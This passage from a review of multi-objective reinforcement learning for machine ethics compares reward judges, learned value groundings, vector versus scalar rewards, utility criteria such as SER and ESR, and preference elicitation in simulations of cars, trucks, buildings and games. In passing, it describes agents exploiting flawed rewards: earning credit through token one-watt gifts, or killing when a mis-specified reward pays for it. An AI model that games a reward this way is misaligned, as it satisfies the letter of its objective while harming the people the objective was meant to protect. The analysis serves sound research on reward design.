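If all six verdicts are neutral, the score is 0.5. The learning agent's reward is the average of the four judges' scores. The rules only have to cover the present step, because the agent learns that storing energy now may help its neighbours in a later shortage.

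Chaput and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with 26 buildings for 10,000 steps. The average reward rose at first but dropped towards the end, mostly because of inclusion. They don't know whether the learning algorithm or the rules caused the drop, though inclusion had the most rules. In another set of runs they introduced the judges one at a time, and the agents adapted to the new values. Designers can add a value without changing the rules for the others, which is an advantage over a hand-tuned total.

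The weak point is the conversion from verdicts to numbers. Under one rule, giving energy away supports sustainability if the amount is greater than zero. A gift of one watt gets the same verdict as a gift of a thousand, so an agent could get credit for token gifts. Five moral verdicts and one immoral verdict give a score of 0.83, however serious the violation.

Averaging the judges' scores loses more information. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.625, and so do four scores of 0.625, although in the first case one value scored 0. Chaput and colleagues also point out that priorities can depend on the situation. A hospital that is desperately short of power should be able to buy from the national grid, even if this is normally bad for sustainability. Fixed weights on the judges can't easily handle such exceptions, so the researchers suggest letting the judges argue or adding another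 judge to settle conflicts.

AJAR, a framework that Alcaraz, Boissier, Chaput and Leturc published in 2023, uses argumentation to judge an agent's actions. A judge considers arguments for and against an action, and one argument can defeat another. For example, the fact that a building is a hospital without power could defeat the usual objection to buying from the national grid. This makes the judgement more flexible, but the result still has to be converted into a number before the agent can learn from it.

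### Learning the numbers from comparisons

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid both hand-written rules and hand-written scores. Their learner receives pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as complete drives. For each pair and each value, it also receives a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first trajectory is:

y = exp A(first) / (exp A(first) + exp A(second))

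Here A is the alignment function that the learner has to discover, and a y of 0.5 means the two options are equally good. With the city route first and the motorway second, y is about 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability.

The learner can work out the difference between the two alignments from y, since ln(y / (1 − y)) = A(first) − A(second). From a ranking alone, it would know that the motorway uses less fuel, but not whether the saving makes up for the lost time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train a neural network for each value to reproduce the comparisons. They prove that perfect training recovers the alignment of every compared trajectory up to a constant, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them all.

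They tested this in a similar firefighting simulation, using 10,000 comparisons, and on a simulated part of Shanghai's road network, using 7,000. They then checked, for several choices of weights, whether the learned grounding ranked 1,000 new pairs of trajectories the same way as the true grounding. The rankings matched in over 98% of cases for the firefighters and in all cases for the roads.

The perfect result on the roads came from an easy task. The network's inputs were the fuel, discomfort and travel time of each segment, and each true value was one of these three, so the network only had to learn which input matched each value. The firefighting result is better evidence because the scores there followed more complicated rules. In both simulations, however, formulas rather than people produced the comparisons.

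People would struggle to say whether a comparison deserves 0.31 or 0.4, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking for ratings on a scale and calculating y from those. But if raters use the full range from 1 to 5 for every value, the gap between best and worst is 4 whether the value is a child's safety or a smooth ride. The rating scale would then determine how the values compare before anyone has chosen a weight.

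After learning the grounding, the method infers each agent's weights from its behaviour. These weights can be wrong when the same choices tend to serve more than one value. For a simulated driver with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Quick routes on these roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry looks like one who cares somewhat about the environment. The inferred weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between new pairs, but a car using them could choose the wrong route in a place where quick routes burn more fuel.

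The method also assumes that people agree on what each value means. Some people understand fairness as balanced give and take, and others as an equal division of work. A single grounding can't represent a group split like this. Someone must also supply the list of values beforehand, and any value left off it gets no number.

### One reward or several

A designer can keep the rewards for different values separate or add them together, however they were obtained. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Vamplew and colleagues argue for keeping them separate, observing that ethical, legal and safety frameworks involve several factors that can conflict. They accept that utility functions can represent these frameworks, but think that maximising a single expected utility is poorly suited to decisions where those factors conflict. They instead propose a vector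 of utilities with a non-linear rule for choosing actions, which might require a minimum level of safety before anything else counts.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) defend a contrary view in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a reward expressed as a single number. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also cover. Their claim is about intelligence, not ethics, since a very intelligent agent could still pursue a reward that leaves out the child in the road. But it suggests that alignment needs no special methods for handling several objectives.

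In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single numerical reward cannot account for all of intelligence. Even if it could, they argue, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would make it an unsuitable basis for human-aligned general AI. The second point matters more here, but it is not obvious how using several rewards would reduce that risk, because one reward can often produce exactly the same behaviour.

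If the weights are linear and fixed, a designer can always combine several rewards into one by adding up the weighted components at each step. Ethical embedding, for example, computes a weight for the ethical objective that is large enough for an ordinary single-reward agent to learn ethical behaviour.

Non-linear preferences are harder to reproduce. Suppose a trip has two legs, and on each leg the car can take a comfortable road worth (1, 0) or a cheap road worth (0, 1). The passenger judges the whole trip by whichever concern has the lower total. Taking one road of each kind gives (1, 1) and a utility of 1, while taking the same kind twice gives (2, 0) or (0, 2) and a utility of 0.

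No fixed reward for each road on each leg can produce this ranking, because the reward on the second leg must depend on the road taken on the first. On the second leg, the reward must be higher for the cheap road if the first leg was comfortable, and higher for the comfortable road if the first leg was cheap. If the car's state records which road it took, a single reward can again give the right ranking.

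So if the state is rich enough and the preference is known and fixed, a reward vector doesn't make better behaviour possible in such cases, but it keeps information that the total loses. At the speed bump, many different vectors would give braking the same total under the first passenger's weights. When a passenger in a hurry gets in, the car can calculate the new utility of braking from the vector, but not from the old total. Designers can also correct a faulty safety score without changing the other components, and an investigator can see which value was outweighed in a decision.

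These practical advantages depend on someone using the components. An agent trained on a vector will drive the same way as one trained on an equivalent total. The vector makes the car safer only if a person acts on the safety component or the designer adds a rule that uses it.

### Reasons of different kinds

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) presents a philosophical objection to using a single reward. Metanormative theory studies what notions such as right, good and reason have in common across morality, self-interest and other areas. It distinguishes an overall verdict on an action from the considerations that contribute to it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and on the way you see a child drowning. Overall, you ought to save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you feel you owe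 your friend an apology.

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what a reward would represent in these terms. It could be an amount of goodness, but a single reward can capture only one respect in which an action is good or bad. Smoking a cigarette is good for someone because it gives pleasure and bad because it harms their health. A reward could also represent a reason for or against an action, but reasons come in different kinds, and a promise and a danger to life can't always be weighed by adding two numbers.

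They think that a reward vector partly solves this, because each component can stand for a different respect or reason. How much it helps depends on how the agent uses the components. If the agent takes a weighted sum, it treats the promise and the child's life as amounts of the same thing when it chooses. Only its record of the separate components preserves the difference between them, though the agent could still use that record to work out that it owes someone an apology.

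A separate moral component also makes it clearer what counts as moral behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues in which a Pac-Man agent learns from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The agent inferred a reward that mixed points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that because no part of this reward represents morality alone, there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

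*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* uses a vector of rewards but ranks the values in a strict order. The agent maximises the highest-ranked value first and considers the next value only among the policies that achieve that maximum.

The first criticism is that the order of values is the same in every situation. A child's welfare outweighs a dinner promise when the child is drowning, but perhaps not when the child only has wet shoes. A weighted sum handles this better, because wet shoes would get a small score. The designer can also make the grounding depend on circumstances, for instance by giving no score to a promise extracted by threats. But this moves judgements about importance into the grounding, where the user's weights can't change them.

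The second criticism is that "achievement", the agent's individual objective, counts as one of the ethical values. It can never rank first, but it can rank above other values. Knoks and Slavkovik think that achievement belongs to self-interest and that an agent that ranks it above a moral value will sometimes choose the less moral policy. The same applies to the passenger's wish to arrive on time. Someone has to decide which components of the vector belong to the ethical standard and which are only the user's wishes, because the vector itself does not distinguish them.

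A reward component also leaves out part of the reason for acting. The reason to brake is that a child is in the road, and a safety score of −3 doesn't contain that fact. Chaput's judges do better because each verdict comes from a rule that refers to the circumstances. If the judges passed on their four scores as a vector instead of an average, designers could see which value was at stake and which rule produced the score.

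Whether an agent has one reward or several, it can still act badly if the rewards are based on the wrong moral values. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a toy problem by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The best policy is to ask first. In the version where killing earns the reward, the agent asks and then kills, which is the right action as measured by that reward.

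### A component for each virtue

Deschamps and colleagues suggest giving each virtue its own reward component. Honesty, like any other value, would then have to be tied to something measurable, and it is hard to see what that could be. A reward function takes states and actions as input, but not motives, so it would give the same reward to an agent that tells the truth because the listener needs to know it and to one that tells the truth because lying is risky.

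Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that responding fittingly to a situation depends on the reason for acting. Someone who gives money to a medical charity because people are dying gets things right, while someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes does not. Both make the same donation, so rewarding the donation can't distinguish them.

Rewarding a virtue can also encourage its excess. On the traditional view, courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, but an agent rewarded for every brave act has a reason to seek out danger. The designer could fix this by giving the highest score to a moderate amount of risk, but would then have to specify how much risk is moderate in each situation.

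In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ghasemi and Crowley treat virtues as dispositions of the whole policy, stable habits that persist when incentives or circumstances change. This is closer to the ordinary idea of character, and researchers can test it by raising the reward for lying and seeing whether the agent stays honest. An agent that maximises a weighted sum will usually lie once that reward is large enough. A reward component for honesty can still make an agent more truthful, but it does so by rewarding honest behaviour, as a safety component rewards safe driving.

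## Settling trade-offs between values

Once every value has a number, the designer has to choose a utility function to combine them. A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one objective make up for any loss on another. Other functions limit this, for example by counting only the worst-served objective. The choice is an ethical one, because different utility functions can lead to very different behaviour even when the rewards and available policies are the same.

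### A policy that no weights select

Deschamps and colleagues describe an autonomous truck that delivers goods for two large clients. The company that owns it wants to make as many deliveries as possible, but a neglected client might end the contract. Suppose the truck can follow three policies. In a day, policy A makes ten deliveries to client 1 and none to client 2, policy C does the reverse, and policy B makes four to each. (B makes fewer in total because the truck loses time driving between the two.)

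None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But a weighted sum never selects B. If client 1 has weight w and client 2 has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w) and B scores 4. One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so either A or C scores at least 5. If the company gradually shifts weight from client 1 to client 2, the truck switches straight from serving only client 1 to serving only client 2.

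If B made six deliveries to each client, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether weights can select a compromise therefore depends on how good the compromise is. Roads and traffic determine that, not how much the company cares about treating its clients evenly.

A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every choice of linear weights and excludes policies that are not best for any choice. Here it consists of A and C. Hayes and colleagues point out that a finite convex coverage set always exists if there are finitely many deterministic policies, which makes it much easier to compute than the full Pareto front. Many MORL algorithms therefore try to find this set, often by training one neural network that takes the weights as an input.

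This is fine for a user whose preferences are linear. But Deschamps and colleagues note that some papers use "Pareto coverage set" and "convex coverage set" interchangeably, although their methods can find only the convex coverage set. A company that chose from a convex coverage set would see only A and C, and might conclude that no compromise exists.

### Minimums and thresholds

The simplest utility function that selects B is the minimum, which Deschamps and colleagues suggest for the truck:

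u = min(deliveries to client 1, deliveries to client 2)

A and C now score 0 and B scores 4. No number of deliveries to client 1 can make up for neglecting client 2.

Using the minimum also has drawbacks. The truck makes eight deliveries a day instead of ten, and extra deliveries to the better-served client don't count, so five deliveries to each client would score higher than four to one and a hundred to the other. Like a weighted sum, the minimum also depends on the scales of the objectives. That isn't a problem when both objectives are measured in deliveries, but it would be if they were safety and comfort.

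A thresholded lexicographic rule combines a ranking of the objectives with a level that counts as enough for each. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a version for Q-learning. The agent first caps its estimate for each objective i at a threshold τᵢ:

capped value = min(τᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a))

It keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the first objective, compares those on the second, and so on down the ranking.

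Suppose a car ranks safety above speed. Without a threshold, it would accept any delay for the slightest gain in safety. With one, it treats all actions that meet the threshold as equally safe and can pick the fastest. It won't choose an action below the threshold, however much faster, if a safer one is available. The threshold works rather like a legal minimum distance for overtaking cyclists, which drivers have to keep but needn't exceed.

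The result depends on where the designer sets the thresholds. Suppose the truck's company ranks client 1 first and sets a threshold of three deliveries for each client. Policies A and B tie on client 1, and B wins on client 2. If the company raises both thresholds to five, A scores 5 on client 1 and B only 4, so A wins and client 2 gets nothing. When no policy can meet the threshold for both clients, the rule becomes a strict ranking again.

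### Averaging before or after

With a non-linear utility function, designers must also decide whether to apply it to average outcomes or to each outcome separately. Let G be the vector of returns from one episode, meaning one complete run such as a day's deliveries, and let E stand for the average over the episodes that a policy could produce. The two criteria are

scalarised expected returns (SER) = u(E[G])

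expected scalarised returns (ESR) = E[u(G)]

Under SER, the agent averages the returns and then applies the utility function to the average. Under ESR, it applies the function to each episode's return and then averages the results. The order makes no difference if the utility function is linear.

It can matter a lot otherwise. If the truck had a fourth option, tossing a coin each morning to choose between A and C for the day, each client would receive five deliveries a day on average. The minimum of these averages is 5, so the coin toss would beat B under SER. But one client would receive nothing on any particular day, so every episode would have a utility of 0.

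| Policy | Average for client 1 | Average for client 2 | Equal weights | Minimum, SER | Minimum, ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C at random | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Either criterion can be right. If the clients only count their deliveries at the end of the year, tossing a coin serves both of them better than B does. But if a client leaves after one day without deliveries, tossing a coin loses the company a client on the first day. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about commuting. An employee with flexible hours can make up for a late day with an early one, so SER fits. An employee who pays a fine for each late arrival needs ESR.

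The disagreement can also arise with utilities other than the minimum. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give a two-step example in which the utility is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. The best policy under SER chooses at random between two lopsided actions, while the best policy under ESR takes a third, balanced action. No linear weighting of the returns selects the balanced action.

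Randomness can be objectionable in itself. Hayes and colleagues observe that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that nobody should run a reservoir with a policy that might empty it and flood a town. But if B were unavailable, tossing a coin would be fairer to client 2 than always following A, because it would give that client a chance. SER with the minimum reflects this difference (5 for the coin toss, 0 for always following A), but under ESR both policies score 0.

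### Harms that cannot be made good

ESR is the better criterion for harms that can't be repaired. If a car injures a child, a hundred careful drives afterwards do not undo the injury. A limit on the car's average number of injuries would let those careful drives offset the bad one, whereas ESR applies the utility function to each drive, so the bad drive scores badly regardless of the others.

ESR doesn't rule out harm, however, because the agent still averages utilities over episodes. Suppose careful driving has a utility of 10 on every drive. Faster driving has a utility of 11, except that one drive in 200 injures someone and has a utility of −100. The average for faster driving is 0.995 × 11 − 0.005 × 100 ≈ 10.4, so the agent prefers it. The designer can make the score for an injury much worse, but with any finite score the agent will accept a small enough risk of injury for some gain.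 Guaranteeing that an agent will obey a norm requires other methods.

The length of an episode also matters, since harms and benefits can cancel out within it. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that one problem can involve harms on several timescales. In their simulation, three workers share three tasks that expose them to different amounts of a toxic substance, and an agent plans their schedule for a month. A high dose in one day can harm a worker, and so can the total over a month or the average over many months. To account for all three, the agent would have to apply a utility function to each step, to each episode (ESR) and to the long-run average (SER).

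Mertens and colleagues' ESR agent kept all three workers near the monthly limit but sometimes exceeded the daily one. The SER agent mostly protected the two more experienced workers, to the detriment of the third. An agent trained on all three timescales at once treated the third worker even worse. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the problem is too hard for an agent to keep everyone safe and that the employer needs more staff or better protection.

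The shape of the utility function may explain the sacrifice better than the timescale does. For the monthly limit, the agent maximises the sum of the workers' scores, each of which is close to 1 well below the limit, 0.5 at the limit and close to 0 far above it. A schedule that keeps all three workers at the limit scores 1.5, while one that keeps two well below it and puts the third far above it scores nearly 2. Because monthly doses vary little between episodes, the second schedule should also score higher under ESR. The ESR agent may have settled on a fairer schedule only because it had not found the higher-scoring one.

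If the utility had been the minimum of the three scores, sacrificing one worker would have yielded almost no utility under either criterion. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, with three training runs per method. It is better evidence that adding up people's scores can be dangerous than that any one criterion protects them.

### A test in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared training methods in Craftax, a computer game in which an agent gathers resources, develops technology and tries to survive. They added three dilemmas, each with a rule against something that they expected to earn points:

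- In No Killing, the agent commits a violation by killing a harmless creature (a cow, bat or snail). It can grow and eat plants instead.
- In Sustainability, each unit of wood that the agent harvests beyond eight in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation, while killing a closer one counts as self-defence.

The first of the four training methods subtracts 10 points for each violation and, in some versions, ends the episode at the first or fourth violation. The second gives the agent a reward vector with one component for the game and one for ethics, and combines them in a weighted sum. The researchers tried five weights for the ethical component, from 0.1 to 10.

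The third, a Lagrangian method, sets a limit on the average number of violations per episode. During training, the penalty for a violation rises when the agent is over the limit and falls when it is under.

The fourth method uses ESR with a smoothed version of the thresholded lexicographic rule. If R is the game score for an episode, v the number of violations and k the number that the designer tolerates, the utility is

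u = R / (1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − v))) − v

With k = 1 and a game score of 34, the utility is 34 for an episode without violations and about 33 for an episode with one. A second violation removes the game score from the utility, which drops to about −2. In a stricter version with no tolerance, each violation also subtracts 10 points instead of 1.

Singh and colleagues trained every version three times with different random seeds, for a billion steps each time. They then ran all the agents in the same version of the game, where a detector counted violations without penalizing the agents. This gave about 2,400 complete episodes for each operating point (one setting of a method).

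On average, the four methods performed equally well. An agent with no ethical training scored about 37 points, and every method scored five to six points less when it cut violations in No Killing to almost none. Between these two extremes, the methods had about the same average number of violations at a given average score.

An agent that kills one creature in every episode has the same average as one that kills ten in every tenth episode and none in the others. Singh and colleagues therefore compared the distributions of violations for three No Killing agents with similar scores.

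| Agent | Average score | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes | Episodes with more than one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, one violation tolerated | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Linear weights, 0.1 on ethics | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The ESR agent exceeded its budget in about ten of the 2,400 episodes, and never by more than one violation. Allowing more killing by raising the tolerance from one violation to two and then four increased the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes to 1.50 and then 2.10, but did not improve the score.

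ESR's advantage over linear weights is smaller than this contrast suggests. The linear agent scored higher than the ESR agent but committed nearly twice as many violations per step. Singh and colleagues call the comparison generous to the linear agent because of its higher score, but on a shared frontier a higher score comes with more violations. With a stricter weight, a linear agent averaged only 1.18 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, at a score of 32.9. Compared with that agent, the ESR agent scored about one point higher and had slightly fewer violations in its worst tenth.

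The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison because its score and violation rate are both close to the ESR agent's. The difference between their results for the worst tenth is small. Singh and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but the ranges they give, 1.04 ± 0.07 and 1.14 ± 0.03, meet at 1.11.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from ESR itself. The researchers checked whether the ESR agent behaved differently because it can see its running totals of points and violations, but a linear agent with the same information still behaved like the other linear agents. However, they did not train an agent under SER with the same non-linear utility, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the function's shape from the effect of applying it to each episode.

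The other two dilemmas provide less evidence. In Sustainability, the ESR agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes and exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, while the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73 and exceeded one in 55%. But one training run collapsed, and the ESR agent had little reason to use its budget, because each violation lost it 1 point and gained it only about 1.1. In Proportional Force, even the agent without ethical training broke the rule only about 14 times in a million steps, so there were almost no violations to prevent.

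All the evidence comes from one game, with rules the researchers wrote themselves. Some of these rules are crude. For example, killing a creature that shoots from six tiles away counts as a violation, even though the creature is a real threat.

In another variant, the researchers trained a network to reproduce their own ordering of episodes instead of writing the utility as a formula. For Proportional Force, the training data contained no episode with more than one violation, and the network ranked three violations above one. A learned utility function can therefore misrank the agent's worst behaviour if the training data contains no examples of it.

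### Why non-linear utilities are hard to optimise

Under ESR with a non-linear utility, the best action can depend on the reward the agent has already accrued, as in the earlier example of a two-leg trip. In a taxi simulation by Kim and colleagues, the ESR agent switched to a second group of passengers after serving the first group three times, while the SER agent kept serving the first.

The usual remedy is to add the running totals to the state and to reward the agent for each change in utility. If R is the vector of totals so far and r the new reward vector, the agent receives

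u(R + r) − u(R)

If utility is the minimum of the two clients' delivery counts, the truck gets a reward of 0 for a first delivery to client 1, then 1 for a delivery to client 2, then 0 for another to client 1. The rewards add up to 1, the minimum of 2 and 1. The first delivery gets no reward, even though the second would have got none without it, so the agent has to learn to value steps that lead to reward only later.

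Singh et al. and Kim et al. both use this technique. The sum is exact only if later rewards count in full, but most training discounts them. Singh et al. found that discounting lowered their ESR agent's score by about 3 points in No Killing but improved its results in Sustainability.

The running totals also make the problem much larger. If each total can take 100 values, two objectives multiply the number of states by 10,000 and four multiply it by 100 million. Kim and colleagues note that the totals are usually continuous, which makes the number of states infinite even in a small problem. Deschamps and colleagues similarly note that the space most MORL algorithms search grows exponentially with the number of objectives. This is a problem for machine ethics because it gives designers a reason to leave some values out.

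SER avoids the dependence on past rewards, but it makes the value of an action depend on the averages that the whole policy produces. Another delivery to client 2 is valuable if the truck's policy otherwise neglects that client, but it does not raise the minimum if client 2 is already the better served. Because the agent can't evaluate actions one at a time, Kim and colleagues optimise how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Their method learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can handle SER, ESR and combinations of the two.

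In Kim and colleagues' taxi simulation, the ESR agent served both groups of passengers in every episode, while the SER agent usually served one group per episode and balanced the two only over many episodes. In a maze with three objectives, SER gave higher average returns than ESR, but they varied more between episodes. They also propose an intermediate criterion, with a parameter that adjusts it between ESR and SER. A company could use it to accept some uneven days in exchange for more deliveries.

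ESR methods do not always score much higher than simpler ones. In one task, a simulated walking robot had two directions of movement as its objectives, and the utility function rewarded specialising in one of them. The best ESR method that Kim and colleagues tested scored 1,251, while an agent that put all its weight on the better direction scored 1,221.

Variance causes a further problem under SER. To improve a policy, many algorithms must calculate how steeply utility rises with each average return, but they have only estimates of those averages. Suppose the utility of a return x is its logarithm, whose slope is 1/x, and the true average is 4. If the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 6, it is right on average, but the average slope is (1/2 + 1/6) / 2 = 1/3 instead of 1/4. On average, the agent therefore overestimates the gain from improving that objective.

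Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how much more experience an agent needs because of this bias. With earlier methods of this kind, the experience needed to come within ε of the best utility grew in proportion to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² in ordinary reinforcement learning. A tenfold gain in accuracy would therefore take about 10,000 times as much experience, instead of 100 times.

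They prove that a better way of estimating the slope restores the ordinary rate, and that a standard algorithm already achieves this rate for very smooth utility functions. Both results assume that the slope changes gradually and that the function is concave, so that gains count for less as returns grow. The logarithm meets both conditions as long as returns stay above zero.

The minimum is hard to optimise because its slope jumps where both clients are equally well served, which is where a fair policy is likely to be. Thresholded lexicographic rules are harder still. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods for such rules were heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and that some agents trained with them never reached their goal. They propose several fixes and a new algorithm, which they say could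 solve these problems. A designer who chooses a threshold on ethical grounds still has to test whether the trained agent respects it.

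## Learning what the user prefers, and keeping up with changes

A utility function can express a user's preferences in detail, but few users could write one. According to the 2024 review by Deschamps and colleagues, most MORL algorithms still require users to supply the function or pick a policy from the Pareto front.

Even simple weights are hard to choose because behaviour does not change in proportion to them. As client 1's weight falls, for example, the delivery truck serves only that client until the weight drops below 0.5, then stops serving it altogether. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) raises this problem and adds that preferences depend on context. Someone who can't stand the cold may put comfort before ecology in winter but not in summer. To state such preferences in advance, users would have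 to foresee every situation in which they matter.

### Questions, demonstrations or both

Alternatively, the agent can find out what the user wants. GUTS, a method by Roijers and colleagues, does this by asking the user questions while the agent learns its task. It can learn non-linear utility functions, and it asks a provably limited number of questions.

However, GUTS works on multi-armed bandits, problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and no choice affects the next one. When driving, braking now changes where the car is a second later, so the limit on questions doesn't automatically apply.

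DWPI, a method by Lu, Mannion and Mason, infers the user's weights from demonstrations. The user doesn't have to answer questions but must be able to do the task. The demonstrations can also be ambiguous. For example, someone who drives slowly may care about comfort or may be nervous.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with questions. First, several experts demonstrate the task, and the method infers a separate reward function from each expert's behaviour by training two neural networks against each other. One network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the other controls the agent and learns to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. The first network then provides the reward function. Designers can add a hand-written reward for the main task.

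The resulting reward vector has one component for each expert, not one for each value. A user can shift weight towards expert 2, but can't tell from the vector which values expert 2 was following.

In the second step, the agent works out how to weight these components. It starts with a probability distribution that treats all non-negative weights up to a certain size as equally likely. It trains for a while using the average weights, then shows the user two of its own trajectories and asks which is better. If R is the vector of total rewards for a trajectory, the method assumes that

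P(user prefers the first) = exp(w·R(first)) / (exp(w·R(first)) + exp(w·R(second)))

Suppose the car is unsure whether its passenger has the bad-back weights (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) or the late-for-the-train weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and thinks both equally likely. It asks the passenger to choose between braking and accelerating at the speed bump. With the bad-back weights, braking has a utility of 1 and accelerating 0, so the passenger would choose braking with a probability of 73%. With the late-for-the-train weights, the utilities are 0.26 and 2.76, and the probability is 8%. If the passenger chooses braking, the probability of the bad-back weights rises from 50% to 91%.

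To choose an informative question, the agent calculates how much of the probability distribution each answer about a pair of trajectories would rule out, and picks the pair whose less informative answer would rule out the most. This rule is flawed because it also gives the highest possible score to two identical trajectories. For such a pair, every weighting gives each answer a 50% chance, so the formula counts either answer as ruling out half the distribution, although neither would teach the agent anything. In Peschl and colleagues' tests, questions chosen by this rule still worked better than random ones.

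### MORAL's experiments

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent could rescue six lost people or use a fire extinguisher. It had a hand-written reward for using the extinguisher and used 50 demonstrations to learn about rescuing people. A program then answered 25 questions in place of a user. It always chose the trajectory with more people saved, and broke ties by time at the extinguisher.

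The trained agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored about 40 for fighting the fire. An older method, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone, saved 5.62 people but scored only about 12 for the fire, even with 1,000 comparisons. MORAL had an advantage in this test because the older method had neither the demonstrations nor the extinguisher reward. Still, the result suggests that a few questions are enough when the agent already has suitable reward components and only needs to weight them.

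In the second grid, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it broke any vase it stepped on. One set of demonstrations focused on helping and the other on cleaning, and both were meant to avoid the vases. After 25 questions, most policies closely matched the simulated user's priorities among the three tasks. The agent broke more vases when delivery had more weight, because the hand-written delivery reward did not account for them.

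The researchers also simulated an adversarial user who always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. Even so, the agent broke fewer vases as training went on. This makes sense because the weights can't be negative, so if both experts' reward functions penalise broken vases, every weighted combination of them does too.

Peschl and colleagues say that this protection requires every reward component to lead to safe behaviour. Their test met this condition only because they left out the delivery reward. If they had included it, an adversary could have favoured deliveries and caused more vases to be broken. In the car, the protection would fail as soon as a designer added a plain reward for speed. Deschamps and colleagues note that the protection has no formal proof.

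Wrong answers were a bigger problem. When the program answered one question in ten at random, the policies matched its priorities much less closely. No people took part in these experiments, and Peschl and colleagues expect human answers to be less consistent than simulated ones.

### When the user can't choose

MORAL makes the user pick one of two trajectories. If one drive is faster and the other safer, the user may be unable to say which is better. Researchers commonly discard such cases, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are informative because they show where objectives conflict. Its method allows four answers: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable.

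Each answer gets a score, and answers with higher scores are more likely. Let δ be the list of differences between the two options, with one entry for each of d objectives. The scores are

- first better: half the sum of the differences
- second better: minus half the sum of the differences
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of the differences) + β

The numbers α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. The standard deviation is large when one option is much better on some objectives and much worse on others.

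With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the probability that a person prefers a drive that is 3 points better than another on all three objectives is about 96%. For braking and accelerating at the speed bump, the differences are −5.4 for speed, 0.6 for cost and 3.1 for comfort, and the probability that the person finds the two incomparable is about 80%. MORAL would have to treat the same hesitation as a weak preference or as noise.

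This approach has two drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that gives sensible answers in extreme cases has a convex loss function for every answer. Training can therefore settle on a suboptimal solution. The method also learns a reward vector but not how the user would trade off its components, so someone still has to choose a policy from the front.

### Asking only about dilemmas

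Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin question the user only in situations where the agent can't satisfy all the user's values well enough. As in Chaput's experiment with judges, their agents manage energy for buildings in a simulated grid and have four values to satisfy. Their method has four steps.

1. The agent learns a range of actions before anyone uses it. One copy gives all four values equal weight, and four others each give one value a weight of 0.9. Together they offer 45 actions in each situation.

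2. The agent checks whether the situation is a dilemma. For each action and value, it divides the expected return by the return it would get if every reward were perfect, which gives a satisfaction level between 0 and 100%. The user has already set minimum levels, for example 60% for both ecology and well-being, or 80% for ecology and only 50% for well-being. If any action meets one of these combinations, the agent acts by itself. Otherwise the situation is a dilemma.

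3. The agent presents the options. It removes any action that another one dominates, as well as near-duplicates. In the experiment, this reduced the 45 actions to between two and seven, with an average of four. The user sees the current situation and what each action would do, and then picks one.

4. The user says where the choice applies by setting a lower and an upper bound for each thing the agent observes, such as the energy available. These bounds define a context. In any later dilemma within the bounds, the agent repeats the chosen action without asking.

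The learning phase has to come first because poor estimates can create false dilemmas. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis, gives an example with two values. One action has well-tested scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Another has scores of 1 and 0.3, but the agent has tried it only once, with a lucky result. If its true scores are 0.75 and 0.3, the first action is better on both values and the agent doesn't need to ask the user to choose.

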